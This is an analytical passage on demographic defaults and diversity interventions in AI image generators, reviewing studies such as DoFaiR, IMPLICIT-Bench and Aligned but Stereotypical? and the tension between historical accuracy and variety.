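The table shows the results for race in DALL·E 3. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages. "Step by step" means that a language model reasoned about the prompt without first having to establish the facts.

| Prompt | Involved accuracy (%) | Right races per picture | Wrong races per picture |
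|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 64.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| ... with step by step | 64.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| ... with recalled facts | 66.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| ... with retrieved facts | 68.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| "Irrespective of their skin color or races" | 56.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| ... with step by step | 62.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| ... with recalled facts | 60.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
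| ... with retrieved facts | 69.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Retrieval works best, with 68.6 and 69.5 per cent. It mostly removes the wrong races from the pictures. DALL·E 3 lost almost none of the races that took part, whereas drawing fewer races at random would have lost many of them. Recalled facts help less, and for the second instruction they don't bring the score back to the baseline. With step-by-step reasoning, the language model could establish that only men took part and then plan how to add women anyway, because the prompt still included the request for diversity.

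The comparison favours retrieval, however, because DoFaiR's labels came from the same kind of Wikipedia search. If Wikipedia is wrong about an event, the prompt and the label can contain the same mistake, and the benchmark will count the picture as correct. Labels written by historians would make the test fairer. Wan and colleagues could not apply the method to Stable Diffusion, which produced distorted images from such long prompts.

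DoFaiR contains only historical events, so it can't show how the method would handle a prompt like "a firefighter". If the software looked up the demographics of fire services and told the generator to match them, it would cancel the diversity instruction in the kind of case it was meant for. The software needs an earlier step that checks whether the prompt calls for facts about particular people.

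A trigger phrase is a poor way to decide when to add variety. The phrase that seemed to set off DALL·E 3's rewriter appears in "a group of Vikings", even though context largely determines what Vikings looked like, but not in "a successful person", which could describe anyone. Baum and Villasenor generated 20 pictures from the second prompt, and all of them appeared to show a young white man.

### When facts do not settle the picture

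Looking up the facts works for the signing of a famous document, but for much of the past nobody recorded who was there. *Synthetic History* (2025) tested images of everyday activities in broad historical periods. It concludes that it could not reliably establish real demographic figures across so many periods and places, so it uses a language model's estimates, which it calls a coarse approximation. Fact-Augmented Intervention would put such an estimate into the prompt as if it were as certain as the race of the Founding Fathers. DoFaiR largely avoids these cases because its makers discarded answers that had no supporting text. It would be safer to let a trait vary within plausible limits when there are few records.

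In other cases the historical record is good, but people disagree about which part of it to show. *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who was collecting pictures of the women's suffrage movement. The participant hesitated to include women who weren't white, because many American suffrage leaders held racist views, but decided to include them after reading about Black women who led their own suffrage organisations. Both choices have a basis in fact. A list of the races involved would permit either picture, and a rule to show the dominant group would leave out the Black organisations.

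Fictional characters have no historical record. Someone who asks for a knight of the Round Table may want a realistic medieval Briton or a figure from a legend that each age has retold in its own way, and it's usually unclear from the prompt which they want. A search will still return information about medieval Britain, and the software may treat an artistic choice as a matter of fact.

Deliberate recasting is even harder for a system that checks facts. Shaw and colleagues cite the musical *Hamilton*, in which people of colour play the Founding Fathers to public acclaim. A designer working on a similar production might type "the Founding Fathers, from diverse racial groups". DoFaiR uses the same words as its diversity instruction, but here they are the user's explicit constraint. A picture that followed them would score lower on the benchmark, and Fact-Augmented Intervention would add an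 instruction to undo them. Under OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o, the user's request should take priority. Software can apply this rule only if it keeps the user's words separate from those the developer added.

### Letting users choose the variety

One way to avoid the problem is to let users choose among varied interpretations instead of changing their prompts for them. Shaw and colleagues had 29 students make collages of ten pictures with four interfaces. In one interface, a language model secretly rewrote each prompt under the leaked DALL·E 3 rule about descent and gender. Another searched Wikipedia for disputed topics related to the prompt, offered several interpretations with a reason for each, and drew a picture only after the user picked one.

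Participants often rejected the results of the hidden rewriting. One said that pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked as if modern people "were slapped into the wrong time period". Others liked the results, including one who found a mixed crowd worshipping Jesus true to life. With the hidden rewriting, participants gave diversity as their reason for about a quarter of the pictures they chose, slightly less than with unaltered prompts. With the Wikipedia interface, they gave it for nearly half. So people may accept variety more readily when they know where it comes from and can refuse it. The study was small, and all the participants came from one university. The task also gave them time to think, whereas someone who wants a quick picture of a doctor may not want to read about controversies first.

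*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a tool that lets users set the variety they want across a batch of pictures. Pictures made with the tool scored 0.65 for diversity, compared with 0.45 when people could only edit their prompts and 0.35 for the original pictures. Some people who could only edit prompts asked for diverse doctors and got a crowd in each picture, when they wanted one doctor in each. An instruction about a whole batch is hard to express to a system that draws each picture separately.

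A generator can also override the user when it receives their exact words, with no diversity intervention. In the *IMPLICIT-Bench* scenes where all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97 per cent of requests that agreed with the stereotype but only 54 per cent of those that contradicted it. In 31 per cent of pictures for the contradicting requests, it drew the stereotype anyway. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man every time. The benchmark deliberately selects scenes with strong defaults, so failures this frequent aren't typical of ordinary prompts.

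### Changing the generator instead of the prompt

Several methods widen the range of people shown without editing the prompt. Fair Diffusion (2023) adds extra guidance at each denoising step, for example towards "woman" and away from "man". Using each direction half the time should produce roughly equal numbers of men and women. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes steering the process away from regions that the model associates with a biased concept. In tests on nurses, firefighters and CEOs, two people inspected 1,200 pictures and found the method effective for gender, ethnicity and age.

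In all three of those jobs, the traits are open. Neither kind of guidance includes historical information, so either kind would also push towards women if someone applied it to the Founding Fathers. Someone must decide in advance which prompts the guidance should affect.

*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method that doesn't require anyone to name the biased traits. It groups generated pictures by visual similarity and steers the model so that no group dominates. This can find imbalances nobody thought to list, but it makes open traits even harder to separate from fixed ones. White men in wigs ought to dominate pictures of the Founding Fathers, and the method cannot distinguish this from a bias. If the model occasionally drew a woman among them, the method might make women more common in these pictures.

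Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A developer can generate batches of pictures, classify the faces, and adjust the model until the share of each group matches a target. The system then doesn't have to detect which prompts need more variety, but the change may affect prompts it was not meant for. *LightFair* (2025), which fine-tunes the text encoder, checked for this by running 16 randomly chosen user prompts through Stable Diffusion before and after fine-tuning. The pictures were almost identical, including those of Cristiano Ronaldo and Taylor Swift.

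A change aimed at occupations need not affect every image of a person. But famous names are an easy test, because each refers to one person with a well-known face. "A Roman senator" would be a harder test, because it is an occupation like those in the training, but its historical context fixes the sex. If the fine-tuned model made half the senators women, it would have learned to vary the people shown in an occupation but not to recognize when the context limits that variation.

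Changing a person in a picture can also change their surroundings. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked for a successful man with his house and found that earlier methods often changed the house when they changed the man's race. Their own method changes his race without changing the house. That avoids the side effect OpenAI found when it added the word "Japanese", but it doesn't help decide whether his race should change.

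*IMPLICIT-Bench* compares steering with prompt rewriting directly. Its steering method shifts the encoded prompt, without altering the words:

new encoding = neutral encoding + α × (encoding of anti-stereotype − encoding of stereotype)

For a mover, the difference might be between "woman" and "man", and α sets the strength. The score is 100 if every picture depicts the prompt and none shows the stereotype. Qwen-Image scored 27.4 unaided. When the methods were told which stereotype the prompt evokes, rewriting raised the score to 36.0 and the best form of steering raised it to 36.9. When software had to find the stereotype in a database, it found the right one for 40 per cent of prompts, and the best score was 30.3. Without any information about the stereotype, rewriting lowered the score slightly.

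Even with the right information, the methods reduced the share of pictures that still depicted the prompt, from 87.5 per cent to 80.4 with rewriting and 67.5 with the best steering. A second judge, a model from a different family, found no significant improvement in the combined score. It is therefore unclear whether steering is better than rewriting, and both depend on knowing what to change. FairPro, a related method, uses the generator's own language model to look for these assumptions.

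Two methods from 2026 do more to preserve what should stay the same. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) preserves the facts stated in a prompt while varying composition, lighting and viewpoint, and was tested on models including GPT Image 2. But a prompt for "the Founding Fathers" doesn't specify their race, so preserving the stated facts would not be enough. *FAGER* (2026) also covers facts that the prompt implies. It compiles and verifies a list of facts, turns the list into questions about the picture, and edits or regenerates the picture if it fails. The list could include who took part in an event. Of all these approaches, *FAGER* comes closest to distinguishing traits that should stay fixed from those that can vary, though it would still depend on the quality of the list.

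### What a variety score rewards

Many of these methods look good partly because of how researchers score them. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025) measure fairness with normalised entropy and utility with CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. They look for settings where neither score can rise without lowering the other. Their finding that most default settings fall short of this is useful for a prompt like "a CEO".

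Entropy, however, is only a proxy for fairness, and it is calculated without regard to the prompt. A generator that draws firefighters evenly from six racial groups scores 1, but so does one that draws the Founding Fathers that way, while an accurate set of pictures of the Founding Fathers scores 0. A developer who chose settings by this score would favor those that distort history most. CLIPScore might not prevent this, because the prompt doesn't mention a race for the picture to contradict.

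Huang and colleagues prove that accuracy limits entropy when both apply to the same questions. If a system picks the right one of *k* groups with frequency *a*, its normalised entropy can be at most

H = [−a log a − (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

For a given accuracy, entropy is highest when the system spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other groups. With four groups and 90 per cent accuracy, entropy can't exceed 0.31. An entropy of 1 requires accuracy to fall to 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

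The limit applies only to questions with one right answer, so developers don't have to trade historical accuracy for diversity in general. A system can draw the Founding Fathers accurately and also draw firefighters with plenty of variety. The "factuality tax" in DoFaiR arises because one instruction applies to prompts that need different treatment.

Combining several measures can create new problems. The fairness score that Huang and colleagues use includes credit for producing the same mix of people in response to opposite questions, such as who has the highest and lowest income. Full credit on that part alone gives a perfect total, so a generator that drew only men would count as entirely fair. They intend this because such a generator doesn't associate men with either extreme, but it means that a perfect score doesn't show that a generator's images are varied.

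A better test would include both kinds of prompt and score them differently, by variety where a trait is open and by accuracy where it is fixed. *MMDT* (2025) moves in this direction with a separate test for what it calls "overkill fairness", in which models draw faces from historical groups. Some prompts would still fit neither category. Baum and Villasenor point out that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should reflect the people who typically live there. No particular passer-by has to be of any one ethnicity, but an even mix of all ethnicities would be wrong in both cities, so a tester needs a reference distribution for each place to score the pictures.

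## What do the generators of 2025 and 2026 fill in?

In March 2025, OpenAI launched the image generator built into GPT-4o and tested it on open and fixed prompts. The open prompts described one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", or a group, such as three construction workers. The fixed prompts included "The founding fathers". The addendum to the GPT-4o system card compares the results with those of DALL·E 3.

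### GPT-4o's defaults

These are OpenAI's results for the open prompts. The three Asian categories are added together here. Higher entropy means a more even mix.

| | DALL·E 3, one person | GPT-4o, one person | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Male (%) | 86 | 79 | 61 | 56 |
| White (%) | 90 | 67 | 81 | 64 |
| Black (%) | 0 | 19 | 3 | 21 |
| East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian (%) | 7 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
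| Latino (%) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Middle Eastern (%) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Light skin (%) | 90 | 59 | 88 | 62 |
| Entropy, sex | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Entropy, race | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o drew a wider range of people than DALL·E 3, but when a prompt asked for one person and stated no traits, it still usually drew a white man. Most of the change in race was an increase in Black people, who were almost absent from DALL·E 3's pictures of individuals, while Asian people became rarer. GPT-4o drew hardly anyone with very dark skin. OpenAI labelled 19 per cent of the individuals GPT-4o drew as Black but 12 per cent as dark-skinned, so if both labels describe the same pictures, more than a third of the Black people had light or medium skin.

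OpenAI reports an entropy score of 0.27 for sex, but a pool of 79 per cent men and 21 per cent women has an entropy of about 0.74. OpenAI probably scored each prompt separately and then averaged the scores, since it says that it computed the shares for each prompt and found them hard to interpret across a wider set. If so, most prompts still produce people of almost only one sex, and the women come mainly from a minority of prompts.

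OpenAI's other measure supports this reading. Only 46 per cent of the prompts for individuals produced both sexes in 20 pictures. A prompt will produce 20 pictures of the same sex more than half the time only if the less common sex has less than about a 3.4 per cent chance of appearing in each picture. The single-sex prompts each have an entropy of 0, so the others must average about 0.59, roughly the entropy of an 86 to 14 split, to produce the overall score.

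Race varies more within a prompt. The pooled racial shares give an entropy of about 0.53, much closer to the reported 0.36, and 85 per cent of the prompts showed more than one race. Images of groups are nearly balanced by sex even when each prompt is scored separately. So a user who asks for three construction workers may well see both sexes, while someone who repeatedly asks for "a doctor" will probably see the same sex nearly every time.

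On the fixed prompts, GPT-4o's pictures matched the expected traits 97 per cent of the time and DALL·E 3's 92 per cent. GPT-4o therefore improved on both variety and accuracy, which fits the argument that the two conflict only when they apply to the same prompt. A generator that drew only white men would also get the Founding Fathers right every time, so the score is informative only if the set has enough prompts like OpenAI's other example, "A stereotypical Indian person", where the usual default would be wrong. The set also covers only groups in which everyone shares the trait, so it is an easier test than a Tokyo street scene.

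### Why DALL·E 3 went from female to male

OpenAI's two accounts of DALL·E 3 seem to contradict each other. In 2023, OpenAI reported that the people in pictures generated by alpha testers tended to be white, young and female. In 2025, it found that 86 per cent of the people in the pictures it measured were men.

The product had changed in between, and OpenAI had removed its diversity rule by January 2024. But the removal alone can't explain the reversal, because it should have brought back the untreated default, which was supposedly female.

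Different prompts are a better explanation. The testers typed whatever they liked, while OpenAI's 2025 examples include doctors and construction workers, so both statements could be true of the same generator.

A later test shows how much wording can matter. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) sent four phrases for an unspecified human, each followed by "photorealistic", to GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana). Each model generated 400 pictures per phrase, 3,200 in all, and the face-analysis software DeepFace labeled them. The table shows the percentage labeled as men.

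| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---:|---:|
| "a human being" | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| "an individual" | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| "a person" | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| "someone" | 27.5 | 0.5 |

GPT Image 1.5 almost always drew a man for "a human being" but usually drew a woman for "someone", though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. Gemini drew mostly women for every prompt, 93.7 per cent overall. The combined share would be 61.5 per cent women, which looks like a mild skew but doesn't describe either model.

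DeepFace labelled about 96 per cent of the people white in both Gemini's and GPT Image 1.5's pictures. It labelled no one Black in Gemini's 1,600 pictures and 38 people Black in GPT Image 1.5's. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image 1.5.

Balestri's result differs sharply from the 67 per cent white that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o, but OpenAI used different prompts and labels. Balestri also used the model through Microsoft's Azure interface with default settings, while ChatGPT users have personalisation settings that can affect the result. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's generators became less diverse.

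The race labels are probably less reliable than the sex labels. For "a person", Gemini's skin tones averaged more than 1.6 points darker than GPT Image 1.5's on the ten-point Monk scale, yet DeepFace classified nearly everyone in both sets as white, possibly including some people of mixed or ambiguous appearance. Balestri suggests that make-up partly explains the darker tones, because the generators often gave women blush, which changes the measured colour of the cheeks.

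### Does a language model make the defaults worse?

Many newer image models use a chat-style language model to read the prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (December 2025, later revised) examines whether this strengthens demographic defaults. The revised version covers eight open models, four of which use such a language model: SANA, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2.

The researchers wrote 1,024 prompts, 256 at each of four levels of complexity. The simplest prompts name only an occupation, such as "A CEO". The second level adds one trait ("An Asian CEO"), and the third adds an activity ("An Asian CEO is listening to music"). At the highest level, a language model has expanded an occupation into a long description. Each image model generated ten pictures per prompt, and a vision-language model classified the main person's gender, age, ethnicity and body type. The researchers did not score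 a trait if the prompt stated it.

Their bias score measures how far the pictures are from an even mix:

bias = ‖p − u‖ / √(1 − 1/N)

Here p is the list of observed shares, u is an even split among N groups, and ‖p − u‖ is the straight-line distance between them. The score runs from 0 for an even mix to 1 for a single group. For two sexes it equals the difference between their shares, so nine men and one woman score 0.8. With ten pictures per prompt, even a balanced generator would average about 0.25 by chance.

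The results for six of the models, averaged over traits, depend somewhat on the judge:

| Model | Language model reads the prompt | Judge: InternVL3 | Judge: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No | 0.806 | 0.748 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| FLUX.1-dev | No | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | No | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.859 |
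| Qwen-Image | Yes | 0.867 | 0.897 |

With InternVL3 as the judge, both models that use a language model score higher than the other four, but the gap between SANA and FLUX.1 Kontext is only 0.02. With GPT-4o as the judge, Kontext scores higher than SANA. The models also differ in maker, training data and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model, but it shows that newer designs haven't removed the skew.

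The paper identifies the system prompt added to the user's prompt as the cause. Qwen-Image's system prompt contains an instruction to describe colour, shape, size, texture, quantity, text and spatial relationships. SANA's contains an instruction to write an enhanced prompt, along with examples. Neither contains an instruction to choose a sex or race.

In these models, the language model turns the system prompt and the user's prompt into lists of numbers, which go straight to the image generator. ChatGPT wrote out a new prompt for DALL·E 3, but these models don't need to, so there may be no rewritten text for a user to inspect.

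To find out what those numbers might contain, the researchers had SANA's language model, Gemma 2, answer the same instructions in words. For "A farmer", all ten answers used male words and all ten pictures showed men. For prompts that named only an occupation, the same sex dominated both the text and the pictures 64 per cent of the time. Agreement fell to 55 per cent for prompts with one added trait and 53 per cent for those with both a trait and an activity.

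The paper calls this agreement meaningfully high, but it needs to be compared with chance. If three quarters of the occupations leaned male and the rest leaned female in both the texts and the pictures, matching them at random would give 62.5 per cent agreement, about the same as the best result. Gemma 2's written answers are also only a guide to the numbers that SANA uses, as the revised paper acknowledges.

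A more direct test is to remove the system prompt. Without it, the language model's word choices no longer leaned either way for 27 per cent of the occupations it had associated with men and 36 per cent of those it had associated with women. But the average bias score of the pictures barely fell, from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA and from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image, and SANA's gender score rose slightly. So the system prompt influences how the language model represents an occupation, but it can't be the main cause of the skew in the pictures.

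Expanding prompts had a clearer effect on Qwen-Image, whose bias score rose from 0.859 for bare occupations to 0.940 for the expanded versions. The rewriter had added some of the traits itself, giving a cab driver "his weathered face" and making a home health aide a woman in her late forties. With expanded prompts, SANA showed slightly less bias according to one judge and more according to another. A rewriter with no demographic purpose can thus strengthen a default, though not in every model.

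### A new system prompt for each request

As a remedy, *Aligned but Stereotypical?* proposes FairPro, which has the generator's own language model write a new system prompt for every request:

1. The software shows the language model the user's prompt and asks which stereotypes, missing groups or cultural assumptions the standard system prompt might lead to.
2. The language model reasons about these problems and writes a system prompt that addresses them.
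3. The generator draws from the new system prompt and the user's unchanged words.

For "An accountant", the language model wrote that people often picture accountants as men and middle-aged or older. It then wrote a new system prompt with instructions to vary gender, age, ethnic background, body type and ability. If the user states a trait, FairPro is meant to vary only the others. In the paper's example, "A female data engineer" produced women of several ethnicities.

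The researchers also tried simpler versions on the bare occupations. Lower scores mean less bias.

| System prompt | SANA | Qwen-Image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| Fixed request for fairness | 0.872 | 0.880 |
| New, without seeing the user's prompt | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| New, without reasoning first | 0.816 | 0.823 |
| FairPro | 0.746 | 0.804 |

A general request for fairness made both models slightly more biased. FairPro did better because it looked for the assumptions behind the particular prompt. Specific information also helped the rewriter in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, which added "regardless of gender" when given the stereotype that movers are men, but otherwise described the mover's work clothes.

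FairPro still leaves most of the skew in place. Across all four levels, SANA's gender score fell from 0.906 to 0.771, roughly equivalent to a change in the split between two sexes from 95/5 to 89/11. Qwen-Image's fell from 0.925 to 0.816, or from about 96/4 to 91/9. When ages were grouped differently, Qwen-Image's average bias score barely changed, from 0.728 to 0.727.

The method adds little time. Writing the system prompt took about 1.6 seconds, compared with roughly 7 seconds to generate a picture with SANA and 35 with Qwen-Image. SANA's pictures matched their prompts slightly less well with the method, while Qwen-Image's matched about as well as before.

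A more serious limit is that the benchmark consists of modern occupations and treats an even mix as ideal for every trait. FairPro instructs the language model to look for a lack of diversity, but not to check whether the historical setting already determines a trait. If a prompt asks for a medieval king without stating his race, FairPro might vary it. The language model may have learned enough history to avoid this, but the results don't show whether it would.

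### Newer systems and more complicated scenes

A test of products from 2026 found that rival companies' image generators share many defaults. *IMPLICIT-Bench* ran its neutral prompts through GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 (Google's name for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) and two open models. A judge rated how strongly each picture showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, Qwen-Image 3.39, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 3.22 and Nano Banana 2 3.16. When the prompt described a bride beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony, all four drew a white couple.

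These averages are high partly because the researchers kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. But GPT Image 2 scored even higher on those scenes, which is good evidence that the defaults aren't limited to one company's model. GPT Image 2 also depicted what the prompt described in 99.6 per cent of its pictures.

Nano Banana 2's lower score is harder to interpret because the model returned no picture for 21.2 per cent of the requests. Most of the unfulfilled requests concerned race, religion or professions. If the missing pictures would have been more stereotyped than the rest, the score understates how stereotyped the model's defaults are.

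*EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven models on scenes in which one person is in danger and another stands nearby. When the prompts stated no traits, most of the people in both roles were men. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image had the lowest overall bias score, 17.55, and GPT Image 1.5 scored 24.63. The two open models, Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.1-dev, scored highest, at about 37. Diversity interventions may have lowered the commercial products' scores, but these products differ from the open models in many other ways.

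Together with Balestri's results, this is another reason not to assume that a generator has a single default. The Gemini model he tested drew a woman nearly every time for "a person", whereas most generators seem to draw men for emergency scenes. The Gemini versions differ, so the newer model may explain part of the change, but the type of scene probably matters too.

When a prompt asks for a story, the generator has to fill in who does what. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) compares single photographs, storyboards and comics. With English prompts, the share of GPT Image 2's results that the study counted as biased rose from 18 per cent for photographs to 29 for storyboards and 40 for comics. Nano Banana 2's share rose from 17 to 35 to 45 per cent. GPT Image 2's share was higher with Korean prompts in all three formats.

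In the comics, GPT Image 2's neutral results fell from 68 to 16 per cent, a much larger change than the rise in biased ones. The remaining results, which presumably reversed the stereotype, therefore also grew, from about 15 to 43 per cent. A photograph can leave it unclear who did what, but a comic has to show it, so both biased and reversed results can increase.

The roles people play can matter more than how many of each group appear. In December 2025, The Guardian's *Google's AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised 'white saviour' visuals* reported on tests of another Google image generator with the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa". Over tens of attempts, all but two pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. Some pictures also included the logos of large charities.

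The word "Africa" makes Black children likely, but it doesn't indicate the volunteer's race or sex. An African volunteer would fit at least as well. The word doesn't imply the huts either, since much of Africa looks nothing like that.

OpenAI's measures for groups could miss this problem. A picture of a white woman with Black children contains more than one race, so a prompt that produced it every time would count as giving varied results, and its racial entropy could also be high. To detect the pattern, a tester would have to count the races of the helpers separately from those of the people being helped.

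### What OpenAI publishes now

In March 2025, OpenAI called entropy and the share of prompts with mixed results its key metrics for future progress on gender. It also planned, in the following months, to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training. Its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report either metric.

OpenAI's April *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers harmful content, biological risks and ways of marking pictures as AI-generated. The September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives results for nine categories of prohibited content, including sexual images, hate and political material. A hate test checks whether the system will make a hateful picture on request, so it doesn't show whether the prompt "a doctor" nearly always produces a picture of a white man.

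OpenAI may still run such tests internally, but without published figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the promised training changed the defaults. Balestri's results for GPT Image 1.5 and *IMPLICIT-Bench*'s for GPT Image 2 cannot replace those figures, because neither used OpenAI's 2025 prompts. If OpenAI published the same table for each new generator, using the same prompts and labels, readers could at least compare the results over time.

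The cards also don't break down the blocked pictures by the sex or race of the people in them, so readers can't tell from them whether the filters change the mix of people who appear.

Images 2.0 can also change what a user asked for. According to OpenAI, its thinking mode learned to turn prohibited requests into safe ones. On prompts designed to break the rules, 6.7 per cent of the mode's pictures broke them before filtering, compared with 22.0 per cent in the ordinary mode. This is reasonable for dangerous requests, but the card doesn't report how often the thinking mode alters harmless ones, or whether it adds a person's sex, age or race when it does.

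## What mix of people should a default aim at?

A default is skewed only relative to some other mix of people, called the reference distribution. Audits have compared the output of image generators with the US workforce, the German workforce, the training data and an even split, and their conclusions depend partly on which they chose. A developer who wants to change a default also has to choose a reference. It could be the training data, the people who do the job, the population of a country or the world, equal shares for every group, a mix that deliberately counters a stereotype, or the user's own surroundings or past choices.

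### Twenty doctors

Suppose a system draws 20 pictures from the prompt "a doctor", with one person in each. The table shows how many women and how many members of each racial group would appear on average under several standards.

The first row shows the default of Stable Diffusion XL, based on 10,000 pictures of doctors in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. The second comes from the same study's sample of 88,714 faces in LAION-5B, which are not only doctors' faces. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* gives the figures for physicians (37 per cent female, 64 per cent White and 5.7 per cent Black). The population row follows the 2020 US census, which counted about 58 per cent of people as non-Hispanic White and 12 per cent as Black.

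| Standard | Women | White | Black | Other groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion XL, unaltered | 1.0 | 12.5 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Faces in the training sample | 10 | 12.6 | – | – |
| US physicians | 7.4 | 12.8 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| US population | 10 | 11.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Equal shares, six groups | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| US physicians, sexes reversed | 12.6 | – | – | – |

The table has no row for the world's population because countries count race differently, and some don't count it at all. But nearly six in ten people live in Asia and nearly two in ten in Africa, so about 12 of the 20 doctors would come from Asia and 4 from Africa. The table also has no row for the user's surroundings because the numbers would differ for each user.

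For sex, the population standards and equal shares all give ten women, or half, so the main disagreement is between that and the workforce's 37 per cent. Race is much harder to settle, because the number of White doctors ranges from 3 to 13 even among the standards in the table.

Stable Diffusion XL's default mix of doctors appears to match the US workforce almost exactly by race, though only one in 20 is a woman. The racial match is partly due to labelling. The study's classifier put 23 per cent of the doctors in a separate Middle Eastern category, while official US statistics have long counted people of Middle Eastern origin as White. Combining the two categories gives 17 White doctors out of 20.

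Users could hardly tell some of these standards apart. A generator that matched the workforce exactly would still produce ten or more pictures of women in about one of every six sets of 20. The difference between the standards matters more over millions of requests.

### Every bias score has a standard inside it

The bias score in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* measures the distance from an even mix. A generator that matched the gender mix of US physicians exactly would score 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26, and one that drew equal numbers of men and women would score 0. If the score measured distance from the workforce instead, the two results would swap. The first generator is biased by the score's definition, but that doesn't mean its pictures misrepresent doctors.

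Normalised entropy is more forgiving. The physician workforce would score 0.95 out of 1 for sex.

Some studies use two standards at once. The study of health workers scores sex diversity out of 5, with the top score for a 50–50 split. It says DALL·E's score of 3.2 aligns well with a workforce that is 37 per cent female, which it equates to 3.7 points. The study therefore treats closeness to the workforce as a sign of realism, but a generator that matched the workforce exactly would lose more than a quarter of the points.

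*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) explicitly compares images with both an even split and the actual workforce. It places occupations on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), with 0 for an even split. Across 685 occupations, the average was 0.08 for the US workforce (about 54 per cent men) and 0.15 for Google's image search results (about 57.5 per cent men). About half of the images' deviation from an even split was therefore already present in the workforce.

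A definition in words can have the same effect. *Ethical-Lens*, a system for making open image models safer, defines bias as disproportionate representation, such as pictures of doctors that show significantly more men than women. By that example, an accurate sample of US physicians would count as biased, because it would also show more men than women.

### Leaving the model alone

Setting no demographic target is defensible. Any target reflects someone's view of how pictures of society should look, and a few companies would be imposing that view on a very large audience. The training data, by contrast, come from many people who photographed and captioned whatever interested them, without a common plan. Users who want a different sort of doctor from the default can ask for one in the prompt.

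However, the training data don't determine a single default. Half the faces in the LAION sample were women's, but Stable Diffusion XL drew men in 65 per cent of its pictures of "a person" and 95 per cent of its pictures of doctors. The comparison is a little unfair because the sample wasn't limited to doctors, but filtering, guidance and preference tuning can also change the mix. Leaving the default alone therefore means accepting a mix that results from decisions made for other reasons.

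The argument that no default is neutral goes further:

1. Any system that draws people produces some mix of them over many requests.
2. The developer can measure this mix and has ways to change it.
3. A developer who releases the system anyway has accepted this mix over the available alternatives.

The natural reply is that accepting an outcome differs from aiming at it. A developer who never considers demographics has treated every group by the same procedure and can't be accused of favouring one. The procedure is neutral in that sense, even if the outcome isn't. But this neutrality is hard to maintain for a developer who has measured the default and already tunes the model to make people's faces prettier.

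The argument shows that developers need a reason for leaving a default alone, as they would for any other choice, but not that they must intervene. Leaving it alone could be the best choice if the available remedies put a Filipino man among the potato kings. Sean Munson, who studied the same problem in image search, took roughly this position in the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015). He accepted that designers might reach different conclusions but wanted them to make "conscious choices".

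An unaltered default can look neutral because viewers are used to it. Ferreira's *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (2024) explains this with the sociological idea of marking. In many societies a white man in a professional setting is unmarked, so nobody notices his race or sex, while a woman or a person of colour in the same setting stands out. Ferreira had ChatGPT write short scenes without demographic details and then draw them with DALL·E 3. All 20 pastors and all 20 judges were white men, though most pictures had women in the background. The sample is small, and Ferreira classified the pictures alone.

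### Matching the people who do the job

If 37 per cent of doctors are women, the simplest honest policy is to draw women in 37 per cent of pictures of doctors. The developer can then defend the default with a public fact instead of a political preference. Accurate output may also make people's own judgements more accurate. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that always gave the correct answer, their own estimates were off by 13.5 points on average instead of 15.0. An algorithm that exaggerated the percentage made people's estimates more biased. People learn much less directly from pictures of doctors than from answers about dots, but the result gives some support to accuracy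 as a goal.

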